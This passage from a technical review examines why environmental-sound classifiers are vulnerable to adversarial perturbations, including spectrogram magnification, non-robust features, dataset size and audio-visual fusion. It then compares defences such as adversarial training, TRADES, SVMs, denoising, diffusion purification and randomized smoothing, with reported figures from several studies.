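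The Carlini-Wagner attack added noise to the silence after a glockenspiel note, as this explanation predicts. But when Subramanian and colleagues ran DeepFool on the same recording, it added little noise to the silence and spread its changes across the spectrum. A single recording can't settle whether the explanation is right. On average, the two attacks had nearly the same SNR. If silence offered a large advantage, Carlini-Wagner would probably have been clearly quieter, although it also produced much more confident mistakes, which complicates the comparison.

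White noise is stronger evidence that magnification alone isn't enough to change a label. At an SNR of 20 decibels, it can raise the quietest bins by tens of decibels, yet most labels in the experiment stayed the same. The networks are evidently robust to large changes in quiet bins if the changes follow no particular pattern. The logarithm lets an attacker make each change with a smaller perturbation, but the attacker still needs the gradient to choose the right changes.

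In most image experiments, the attacker alters the pixels that the network receives, and the perturbation budget applies to those same pixels. When an attacker alters a recording, the budget applies to the sound, and the logarithm then magnifies part of the change before it reaches the network. An attacker who alters the log-mel values directly doesn't benefit from this magnification.

### Patterns that people do not rely on

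Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. If some of these patterns are very faint, an attacker can add one class's pattern to an example of another. The network then gives the wrong label because it uses real evidence that people ignore.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on photos in 2019. They perturbed training photos until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the photos to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photos still recognised ordinary test photos far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained information that predicts the classes in ordinary photos. Studies that separate coarse and fine detail in photos with the Fourier transform have also found that image networks can use fine detail that people barely see.

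The wrong labels that sound classifiers give under attack offer some evidence about why they are vulnerable. Subramanian and colleagues found no acoustic explanation for these labels, which clustered on "tearing" under the DeepFool attack and, less strongly, on "telephone" under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Similar instruments weren't much easier to confuse than dissimilar ones. In targeted L-BFGS attacks, the average SNR was 52.2 decibels for getting a snare drum classified as a cello and 52.1 for getting it classified as a bass drum. Cellos were easiest to pass off as violins, and vice versa, but by one decibel at most.

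These results suggest that the networks use patterns people don't hear. However, the same results would occur if the effects of many small changes added up, because a combination of changes that causes an error doesn't have to resemble a recognizable sound.

Repeating the relabelling experiment on ESC-50 could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would perturb each clip towards a randomly chosen wrong label, give it that label, train a new network on these clips and test it on ordinary recordings. Accuracy well above the 2% expected by chance would show that the perturbations contain information about the sounds.

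Attack transfer is a less direct test of whether a perturbation contains real evidence for the wrong class. If it does, different networks should tend to make the same mistake. VGG13's adversarial examples usually caused the same mistake in a closely related network with the same front end, but not in the two DenseNets, whose front ends differ. Any shared patterns may therefore be specific to one kind of spectrogram or one family of networks.

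Overlapping windows also limit how far findings about image classifiers apply to spectrogram classifiers. Because the windows overlap, a real sound can't change neighbouring bins independently, so an attacker who alters the recording has less control over fine detail than one who alters the spectrogram directly.

### Filters designed for pictures

A convolutional image network applies the same small filters across the whole spectrogram, even though moving a pattern up raises its pitch. The parts of one sound can also be far apart on the spectrogram. A bark with a pitch of 500 Hz also has energy at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 Hz, and on a 128-band spectrogram a three-by-three filter can't cover two of these frequencies at once. The network might therefore rely on local textures, which an attacker can imitate more easily than a whole sound.

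The evidence that unsuitable filters make a network fragile is weak. Square filters suit photographs well, yet an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still loses all its accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. Waveform networks, whose filters slide only along time, also fail. Networks without convolutional filters are not consistently more robust. Results for transformers conflict, and Kereliuk and colleagues found a convolutional music classifier harder to fool than one that worked frame by frame. A more direct test would compare square filters with filters that span the whole frequency axis, in otherwise identical networks.

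Treating a spectrogram as a colour picture creates an extra weakness. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe spectrograms as 8-bit colour images, in which three colour values represent one sound strength. A 128 by 128 image therefore has 49,152 numbers instead of the 16,384 it would have with one value per pixel. If the attacker can change each colour value separately, the ratio between the effects of computed and random changes rises from 128 to 222 in the linear example. This increase comes entirely from how the software draws the spectrogram, so an attacker who can alter only the recording can't exploit it.

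### Small datasets

ESC-50 has 40 clips of each class, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photos of each. When clips are scarce, many decision boundaries fit the training data equally well, and the one the network learns may pass very close to real recordings.

Some results suggest that classifiers trained on less data are more vulnerable. ESC-50 was the most vulnerable of the three datasets in Dettmer and colleagues' filter attacks. In the 2020 preprint by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack on Fourier spectrograms needed up to 3,342 gradient computations per batch on UrbanSound8K, compared with at most 2,008 on ESC-10, which also has ten classes but less than a twentieth as many clips. Some attacks also needed less computation when the researchers left altered copies of the recordings out of the training data. But computation doesn't measure the size of a perturbation,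 and the datasets differ in more than size.

Much larger datasets don't remove the vulnerability. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022), Li, Qu and colleagues trained a network on mel spectrograms from about 2 million AudioSet clips. A 20-step PGD attack still reduced its mean average precision from 0.383 to 0.183. Image networks trained on thousands of examples per class are also vulnerable, so a shortage of data can't be the main cause.

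A shortage of recordings may still make classifiers more vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that attacks tended to reduce accuracy less for classes whose clips lay close together in the network's internal representation. Simple sounds such as sirens, bells and children crying were also harder to attack than traffic and machinery. More recordings might therefore help some classes much more than others.

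### Spectrogram or waveform input

If spectrograms were the main cause of the vulnerability, networks that take the waveform directly should be much harder to fool. Subramanian's single pair of DenseNets gives this some support, since the log-mel version was fooled by perturbations 10 to 14 decibels quieter than those that fooled the waveform version. This is the most useful comparison available because the networks are similar and both were attacked through the audio.

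Esmaeilpour and colleagues also trained several waveform networks on environmental sounds. Attacks reduced these networks' performance by only about 30% on average, while the attacks on spectrograms had success rates above 90%. A weak search for waveform perturbations may explain the difference, because the researchers describe the waveform attacks as requiring a great deal of computation. Abdoli and colleagues had already fooled waveform networks on 83% to 92% of UrbanSound8K clips with a single fixed perturbation for each network, which is harder than perturbing each clip separately.

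A larger comparison of speech systems suggests the opposite. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tested 12 detectors of computer-generated speech, six that take waveforms as input and six that take spectrograms. The table gives the average area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one real and one fake recording.

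| Attack | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Under PGD, the waveform detectors ranked 91% of pairs in the wrong order. The spectrogram detectors did better, but PGD did no more damage to them than FGSM did. A well-tuned iterative attack should do more damage than FGSM, so PGD may not have worked properly on them. The 12 detectors also have different designs, and the task has only two classes.

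Neither kind of input protects a classifier from attack. The DenseNet results suggest that a log-mel front end can make an attack on the audio quieter, but the results from Uddin and colleagues are a good reason not to generalize from this.

### Starting from ImageNet weights

Some sound classifiers start from weights learned on ImageNet photos and might inherit the weaknesses of image networks along with their useful filters. Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked networks of this kind but had replaced the first layer, so any inherited weakness would have to lie in the later layers.

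A sound classifier can be vulnerable without weights pretrained on photos. An image network's two-dimensional weights don't fit the waveform DenseNet's one-dimensional filters, yet the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks made it misclassify nearly every clip. ImageNet weights could still affect how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

To measure that effect, researchers could train ResNet-18 on ESC-50 from three starting points: random weights, ordinary ImageNet weights, and weights from a network trained to resist attacks on photos. They would then attack the audio at the same SNRs, using only clips that all three networks classify correctly.

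If the robust weights helped, some of the resistance learned on photos would have carried over to sound. If they didn't, further training on spectrograms might have erased that resistance, and repeating the test with the earlier layers frozen would help show whether it had.

### Attacking hearing and sight in the same system

Audio-visual networks seem to offer a fair comparison of sound and images, because an attacker can perturb only one of the two inputs while the events and labels stay the same. One part of the network processes a video's sound, another processes its images, and a final classifier combines them. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found across several benchmarks that standard fusion models are vulnerable even when an attacker perturbs only one source.

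Three studies ran such attacks on versions of Kinetics-Sounds, a set of short YouTube videos of activities such as chopping wood and tap dancing. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) used FGSM. Li and colleagues used PGD with a Euclidean budget, as did *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which used one ResNet-18 for audio and another for video. The table shows the accuracy of each study's basic audio-video network.

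| Study | No attack | Sound attacked | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | 72.4% | 36.4% | 26.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 86.5% | 85.6% | 6.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 64.3% | 11.0% | 61.6% |

The last two rows are almost opposites. A result from Yang and colleagues helps to explain why. For an attack on one sense, they prove that the smallest perturbation δ that can change the label satisfies

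‖δ‖₂ ≥ L / (c · τ)

Here L is the correct label's lead over its closest rival, which is the same whichever sense the attacker chooses. The factor c is the weight the final classifier gives to the attacked sense, and τ is the fastest rate at which the evidence from that sense can change as its input changes. Only τ describes how fragile the sense is, because a large c can make a sense look fragile when the classifier just relies on it heavily.

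The networks differed in how much they relied on sound and images. Yang's network relied more on sound, and its accuracy fell to 23.0% without sound and 48.0% without images. Li and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that video dominated in their Kinetics-Sounds network. On AudioSet, where sound matters more, their attacks on sound and video had similar effects, reducing mean average precision from 0.427 to 0.310 and 0.339 respectively. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, trained another network on Kinetics-Sounds that relied mostly on images. Hiding part of the images reduced its accuracy by 12.3 percentage points more than hiding the same share of the sound.

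Whether audio or images are more vulnerable can even depend on how a network combines them. On a small set of music videos, Tian and Xu tested one network that added the audio and image features together and another that concatenated them. Both were 88.5% accurate without an attack. Attacking the audio reduced accuracy to 35.6% in the first network and 51.9% in the second, while attacking the images reduced it to 45.2% in both. The first network was therefore more vulnerable to attacks on the audio, and the second to attacks on the images.

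The figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough correction for how much the network relies on each sense, if the performance lost by removing a sense indicates that reliance. Performance fell by 16 percentage points when the images were removed, but by only 3 when they were attacked. It fell by 41 points when the sound was removed and by 53 when the sound was attacked, so the perturbed sound was worse than no sound. This suggests that the audio part itself was more fragile at the chosen attack budget.

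That budget was a Euclidean length of 1.0 for both sound and images, which could favour the attack on sound because the same length can be a much stronger perturbation relative to a smaller input. Suppose the entries of both inputs have a standard deviation of 1. Three colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels then have a combined length of about 672, which puts the perturbation 57 decibels below them. A spectrogram the size of the dog bark's has a length of 166, so the same perturbation is only 44 decibels below it. The number of frames matches Yang's experiment, but the input sizes and scaling are assumptions.

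### Testing each sense separately

Tian and Xu also trained separate networks on only the sound or only the images, then attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.06. Attacking the networks separately avoids the problem of reliance. The table compares them on the music videos (MIT-MUSIC), Kinetics-Sounds and AVE, a dataset of everyday audio-visual events.

| Dataset | Sound only, no attack | Sound only, attacked | Images only, no attack | Images only, attacked |
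|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 59.6% | 0.0% | 81.7% | 11.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 36.0% | 1.9% | 66.1% | 18.7% |
| AVE | 29.9% | 1.2% | 65.2% | 17.7% |

Assuming the attack corrected no existing mistakes, the sound networks kept at most 5% of their correct answers, while the image networks kept 14% to 28%. But when the researchers combined sound and images in their standard network, attacking the images did more damage on all three datasets. The combined network relied less on sound than on images.

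This still doesn't show that spectrogram classifiers are more fragile than image classifiers, because the sound network took waveforms as input. It was also much less accurate than the image network, and only the image network started from pre-trained weights.

Using the same ε doesn't make the attacks equal either. If samples run from −1 to 1, changing every sample by 0.06 gives an SNR of only about 4 dB for a recording with an average amplitude of 0.1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the same ε is about 15 of 255 grey levels, nearly twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Both perturbations are large, and there is no reason to think people would find them equally noticeable.

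None of these experiments compares sound and image classifiers under matched conditions, so none shows that sound classifiers are inherently more fragile. A fair comparison would train the same network on similar numbers of photos and spectrograms, with the same number of classes and similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. It would then use human tests to set the size of the perturbations, for example at the level where people can tell an altered photo or recording from the original three times out of four.

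## Adversarial training and other defences

Adversarial training has improved the robustness of image classifiers more reliably than any other defence. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and methods built on it have raised robust accuracy from zero to about 75%, though they usually lower accuracy on unaltered photos.

Many other defences seemed effective until researchers tested them properly. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues describe a 2018 finding by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that common defences obscured the network's gradients, and that stronger attacks could get round this. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can run that step normally on the forward pass and use the gradient of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

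Simple defences for sound fail in the same way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, tested five of them on recordings of spoken digits, including smoothing, downsampling and filters that remove some frequencies. Robust accuracy was 1% against an adaptive attacker using 100 steps of PGD, the same as with no defence. Resampling had restored nearly half the labels in Subramanian and colleagues' tests, but their attacker hadn't planned for it.

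### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training clips. Adversarial training instead lowers the average of the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over clips x with labels y. For each batch of clips, the program attacks the current network to find δ, then adjusts the weights so that the altered clips get their correct labels. The next attack targets the adjusted network, so the altered clips keep changing during training.

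The linear classifier with four frequency bins shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered clips. The worst perturbation lowers its score by 4.5ε, where 4.5 is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so a larger weight on any bin lets the attacker lower the score further. Suppose a bark shifts one bin by only 0.02 in the helpful direction, while the attacker can shift it by 0.05 in the other. Any weight on that bin does more harm than good under attack, so adversarial training pushes it towards zero. The classifier then loses a weak cue that would have helped it on unaltered clips.

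A refinement called TRADES, which Heinrich and colleagues adapted for bird sounds, treats accuracy and stability as separate goals:

min over θ of E[ J(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x + δ), f(x)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered clip. In the second term, D measures how much the network's output changes when the attacker perturbs the clip, whether or not the original output was correct. A smaller λ gives more weight to keeping the output stable.

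Finding the inner maximum takes a lot of computation. With ten-step PGD, each weight update requires eleven backward passes instead of one. FGSM requires only two, which is why three of the four sound studies below use a one-step attack. However, a network trained this way may resist one-step attacks but still fail against iterative ones, a risk well known from work on images.

### First attempts on music

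Kereliuk and colleagues tried adversarial training on their two music genre networks in 2015. For each clip, they chose a random label, took one gradient step on the spectrogram, and trained the network to classify the altered spectrogram as the correct genre. They then repeated their original attack, with no effective limit on the perturbation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
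|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame, ordinary training | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Frame by frame, adversarial training | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

With no limit on the attack, the SNR is a fairer measure than accuracy, but it hardly changed either. Fooling the frame-by-frame network took a perturbation only 1.3 decibels louder, while the defence lowered its clean accuracy by eight percentage points.

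Kereliuk's group suggest that adversarial examples are so densely packed in a high-dimensional space that training on a few of them doesn't help with the rest. Later image results suggest this isn't true in general, since training on PGD examples does help with new ones. The group's training examples may have been too weak. They say their one-step method often confused the network but rarely made it confident in the wrong genre. They also generated the training examples without the projection that the real attack used to keep its spectrograms consistent, so the networks trained on arrays that no recording could produce.

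### Six networks on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues ran the largest test of adversarial training on environmental sounds. They trained GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet on Fourier and wavelet spectrograms, with and without tonnetz features, which describe harmonic relations between pitches. They then retrained each network on FGSM examples and attacked it with BIM-a, BIM-b, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and a black-box method.

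The table shows their results averaged over the six networks, with the reported drops in accuracy taken as percentage points. The last column compares the perturbation needed to push the fooling score above 0.9 after adversarial training with that needed before.

| Dataset and input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, Fourier | 67.5% | 57.2% | 1.9 times |
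| ESC-50, wavelet | 68.9% | 55.3% | 1.8 times |
| ESC-50, Fourier and tonnetz | 68.2% | 44.9% | 1.9 times |
| ESC-50, wavelet and tonnetz | 68.8% | 48.8% | 2.1 times |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier | 88.0% | 72.4% | 1.8 times |
| UrbanSound8K, wavelet | 89.1% | 72.1% | 2.3 times |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier and tonnetz | 88.4% | 66.1% | 2.0 times |
| UrbanSound8K, wavelet and tonnetz | 89.4% | 65.4% | 2.0 times |

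Adversarial training reduced accuracy substantially, by between 6.9 points for GoogLeNet on ESC-50 with Fourier spectrograms and 29.1 points for ResNet-18 on UrbanSound8K with wavelets and tonnetz features. Adding tonnetz features raised average accuracy by less than a point before adversarial training, or slightly lowered it, and made the drop from adversarial training considerably larger.

In return, the attacker needed a perturbation about twice as large on average, with individual ratios between 1.4 and 2.9. Doubling a perturbation's Euclidean length makes it 6 decibels stronger. This gain is small compared with the difference between a computed perturbation and white noise, which must be at least 30 decibels stronger to have the same effect.

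Without a limit on the perturbation, every retrained network again had a fooling score above 0.9, as any classifier would. With the perturbation's Euclidean length limited to 3, the scores were between 0.49 and 0.59. On ESC-50 with Fourier spectrograms and tonnetz features, the retrained networks averaged about 45% accuracy without any attack, so they already misclassified about 55% of clips, but their average score under attack was 0.54. An attack can't reduce a network's mistakes except by accident, so if the drops in accuracy are in percentage points, the scores can't be plain shares of misclassified clips and don't show that the attacks failed about half the time. The ratios are therefore safer evidence than the scores.

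The limit was also fairly tight. Each spectrogram had 1,568 by 768 entries, or about 1.2 million. If their values ran from 0 to 1, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 3 would change a typical entry by 0.0027, or 0.7 of a grey level out of 255. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 images allows changes of up to eight levels.

Which network appears most robust also depends on the measure. AlexNet had the lowest fooling score on all eight combinations of dataset and input, while ResNet-56 had the largest increase in the required perturbation on four of them. That increase is a ratio, so a very fragile network can double its resistance and remain fragile. The required perturbations themselves, in decibels, would show which network is the most robust.

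### Training against filters

Dettmer and colleagues trained the transformer PaSST against their filter attack, which changes the gain of whole frequency bands. For each dataset, they trained one model at every value of ε from 0.1 to 1.0, then attacked each model with filters across the full range.

On ESC-50, training with even small values of ε made the transformer much more accurate under attack. The protection weakened once the attacker's filters exceeded the limit used in training. Clean accuracy fell slightly, with larger drops for models trained against strong filters. Each curve comes from a single model, and the ordinary models had varied noticeably between training runs on ESC-50, so small differences between neighbouring curves may be due to chance.

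This trade-off is much better than the one in the study of six networks. One likely reason is that the attacker controls only 128 gains, so the attacks used in training can cover more of the possibilities. Another is that PaSST started from AudioSet weights. However, the test used the same attack as the training, and a version with the exact gradient might find filters that the models haven't learned to resist. The researchers did not test whether the models resist ordinary perturbations of single entries.

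Training took up to ten times as long, especially on the two larger datasets, of musical notes and spoken commands. ESC-50 has 1,200 training clips, so even a tenfold increase would be manageable.

### Bird sounds, where clean performance rose

Heinrich and colleagues used adversarial training mainly to help classifiers cope with new recording conditions. Most of their training recordings come from people who pointed a microphone at one bird. The test recordings come from unattended recorders at seven sites, with overlapping songs, wind and different equipment. They trained the convolutional network ConvNeXt and a second model, AudioProtoPNet, which adds a final stage that compares each recording with learned examples of typical bird sounds.

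They combined TRADES with a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, and generated the input perturbations with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.1. The clean score in the table is mean average precision, averaged over species and then over the seven sites. The other columns show the share of performance that remained after ten steps of PGD.

| Network and training | Clean score | Attack on labels, ε = 0.01 | Attack on labels, ε = 0.05 | Attack on internal representation, ε = 0.05 |
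|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.10 | under 0.01 | 0.27 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial | 0.42 | 0.15 | under 0.01 | 0.56 |

AudioProtoPNet's clean score rose from 0.38 to 0.42, a relative gain of 10.5%. At the noisiest site, with many overlapping songs, it rose from 0.25 to 0.32. At the site where the score was already 0.68 with ordinary training, it didn't change. A second form of training, which perturbed each clip to change the network's internal representation as much as possible, gave smaller gains.

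Robustness also rose, but much less than the clean result might suggest. After training at ε = 0.1, neither network performed usefully against a label attack half that size. Protection against attacks on the internal representation was much stronger, but an attacker who wants a wrong label has no reason to use that weaker method. The poor robustness to label attacks may be due to one-step training, to training perturbations too large for the network to learn to withstand, or to both.

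### How clean performance can rise despite a trade-off

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7 to 29 points on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, but improved the clean score on bird recordings. The most likely explanation is how much the test recordings differ from the training recordings. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint cues. If the test clips come from the same collection as the training clips, those cues still predict the label, so relying on them less reduces accuracy. If the test clips were recorded with a different microphone in a different forest, many of the cues no longer hold, and a network that relied on them was already making mistakes.

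Heinrich's group checked this by estimating how far each site's recordings differed from the training data. Sites with larger differences tended to gain more, with rank correlations of 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for the method based on internal representations. With only seven sites, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

TRADES also keeps the loss on unaltered clips in its objective, whereas Alfonso Sallo's group used only the loss on adversarial examples. The bird networks gained little robustness to label attacks, so any resulting loss of performance on unaltered clips may have been small. Ordinary training used neither adversarial examples nor weight perturbation, so some of the gain on unaltered clips may come from the weight perturbation. The choice of input perturbation evidently mattered too, because the less successful method used the same weight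 perturbation.

Some of the image research that Heinrich and colleagues cite finds an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, particularly when training data are plentiful. Other work argues that no trade-off is necessary. If sounds of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier can label every clip correctly and give the same label to everything within ε of it, but it is hard to find that classifier from a limited number of examples.

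The explanation above could be tested directly on environmental sounds by training the same network on ESC-50 with and without adversarial examples, then testing both versions on the held-out fold and on new recordings of the same 50 classes made with other microphones. If the explanation is right, the adversarially trained version should be less accurate than the other on the held-out fold but at least as accurate on the new recordings.

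### A support vector machine on local features

Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) instead replaced the neural network with a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They expected the SVM to be harder to fool if it received a short list of features rather than a whole spectrogram.

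Their system starts from the same sharpened and smoothed wavelet spectrograms that they gave AlexNet and GoogLeNet. It divides each spectrogram into square zones between 16 and 128 pixels wide and slides an 8 by 8 grid across each zone. The SURF algorithm, developed for matching photographs, summarises the local changes in brightness as 64 numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar summaries, and the system describes each new summary by its distances from the group centres. The SVM classifies the result.

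This system was about 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the better of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The gap was smallest on UrbanSound8K with wavelets, where the system reached 86.4%, and largest on ESC-50 with pooled spectrograms, where it reached 60.1%.

Two attacks designed for SVMs fooled the system 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for a plain linear SVM. One of them, label flipping, corrupts the labels of the training data and doesn't produce adversarial examples. The other, the evasion attack, moves an input across the SVM's boundary and is the relevant test here. It fooled the system 58% to 62% of the time, so the system still classified about 40% of the altered examples correctly on every dataset.

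Examples made for AlexNet and GoogLeNet fooled those networks more than 90% of the time but fooled the SVM system less often, mostly between 42% and 53% of the time, with one exception at 60%. This difference is weak evidence that the SVM system is more robust, because the attacks targeted the networks. Evasion examples made for SVMs likewise fooled the networks only 41% to 55% of the time. On ESC-50, the SVM system misclassified about 40% of clips with no attack, so the transferred examples raised its error rate by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

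An adaptive attacker would work backwards through the whole system, from the SVM to the spectrogram. SURF and the clustering make this harder, but the attacker could replace them with smooth approximations on the backward pass, as Athalye's group did with other defences. Esmaeilpour and colleagues do not describe such an attack. The advantage over a linear SVM may be real, but it is unknown how much protection would remain against an adaptive attacker.

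### Denoising and detection

The denoising autoencoder that smoothed the spectrograms contributed more to the SVM system's measured robustness than any other preprocessing step. Without it, robustness fell by about 9 points against attacks made for SVMs and 6 against those made for neural networks, and accuracy fell by about 8. Such an autoencoder tends to remove fine detail that doesn't resemble its training data, but an adaptive attacker can use its gradients.

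Alexandropoulos added a denoising autoencoder to models for ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, including PaSST and AudioCLIP. The autoencoder reduced the success of his black-box attacks by 5% to 10% for every model and barely affected accuracy on clean recordings. This is stronger evidence for the defence if the search queried the model with the autoencoder in place, because a black-box search uses whatever labels the model returns and would have adapted to the defence automatically. The reduction is small either way, and a white-box attacker would be much stronger.

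The same autoencoder can also detect attacks if the system classifies each clip before and after denoising and flags those whose label changes. In Alexandropoulos's test, every clip it flagged was adversarial, but it caught only about 34% of the adversarial clips. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to evade it with a perturbation that produces the same wrong label before and after denoising.

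### Diffusion purification

A stronger kind of purifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. Instead of starting from pure noise, the defence starts from the suspect recording x and adds just enough noise to drown out the perturbation:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise and a is a number slightly below 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation, and the classifier receives the result. DiffPure introduced this method for images.

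Wu and colleagues adapted it to waveforms under the name AudioPure and tested it on spoken digits. Their fully adaptive attack computed gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Because the purifier adds fresh noise on each run, they also tried averaging the gradient over several runs, which made little difference. The table shows accuracy after 100 steps of PGD.

| Defence | No attack | Maximum-norm attack | Euclidean attack |
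|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| Purifying the waveform | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Purifying the spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% |

Purifying the waveform worked best, and unlike adversarial training it didn't require retraining the classifier. Applying an image-style diffusion model to the spectrogram was clearly less effective than this redesign for sound, especially against the Euclidean attack. Wu's group suggest that this is because the spectrogram contains less information than the waveform. Few other studies have directly tested an unchanged image defence on spectrograms.

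The attacks were quiet, with a maximum-norm limit of 0.002 per audio sample, a fifth of the limit that Bhattacharya and colleagues used on urban sounds. A louder attack needs more noise to cover it, which also erases more of the recording. At a limit of 0.016, after only ten steps of PGD, accuracy was 69% with the best setting and 53% with the default.

According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), most work on diffusion purification of audio has concerned speech recognition. There appears to be no published test on environmental sounds. These may be harder to purify than spoken digits, which are short and resemble one another. Rain, sea waves and a running tap sound much like noise, so a diffusion model might remove or alter some of the features that identify them.

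### Guarantees from added noise

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Randomized smoothing is the usual method for large networks. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a tight guarantee for it. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

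R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, the method certified correct labels for 37% of ImageNet photos against perturbations up to a length of 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 57%.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) applied randomized smoothing to ESC-50, using its official folds. They added noise to the waveform, classified 10,000 noisy copies of each clip, and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

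| Noise σ | Clips with a correct, certified label | Median certified SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 68.7% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 68.5% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 68.2% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 65.5% | 72.9 dB |

About two thirds of clips therefore have a guarantee, but only against extremely quiet perturbations. Subramanian and colleagues' DeepFool attack averaged about 50 decibels, so its perturbations had roughly 200 times as much relative power as the loudest ones the guarantee covers for the median clip.

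The median radius is exactly 3.2σ at every noise level, which is the most that 10,000 copies can prove. The typical certified clip therefore kept its label in every single copy, and the small radius reflects the quiet noise more than any weakness in the classifier. Louder noise would give larger guarantees for as long as the classifier could cope with it. Park's group scaled each clip to an average amplitude of 1, and a five-second clip at their sampling rate has 80,000 samples, with a combined length of √80,000, or about 283. The certified SNR is then

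20 log₁₀(283 / 3.2σ) = 20 log₁₀(1/σ) + 39 dB

and the first term on the right is the SNR of the added noise. To certify a clip against perturbations at 50 decibels, the classifier would have to give the same label almost every time in noise at 11 decibels, which is far louder than the white noise that changed a fifth of the labels in Subramanian's tests. Using a hundred times as many copies would gain less than 3 decibels.

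The guarantee also depends on where the system adds the noise. Adding it to the log-mel spectrogram instead of the waveform, with σ = 0.02, raised the share of certified clips from 65.5% to 68.4%. But that certificate covers changes to log-mel values, and a quiet alteration to the recording can change some of those values greatly. The 65.5% figure is therefore more useful for assessing robustness to altered recordings.
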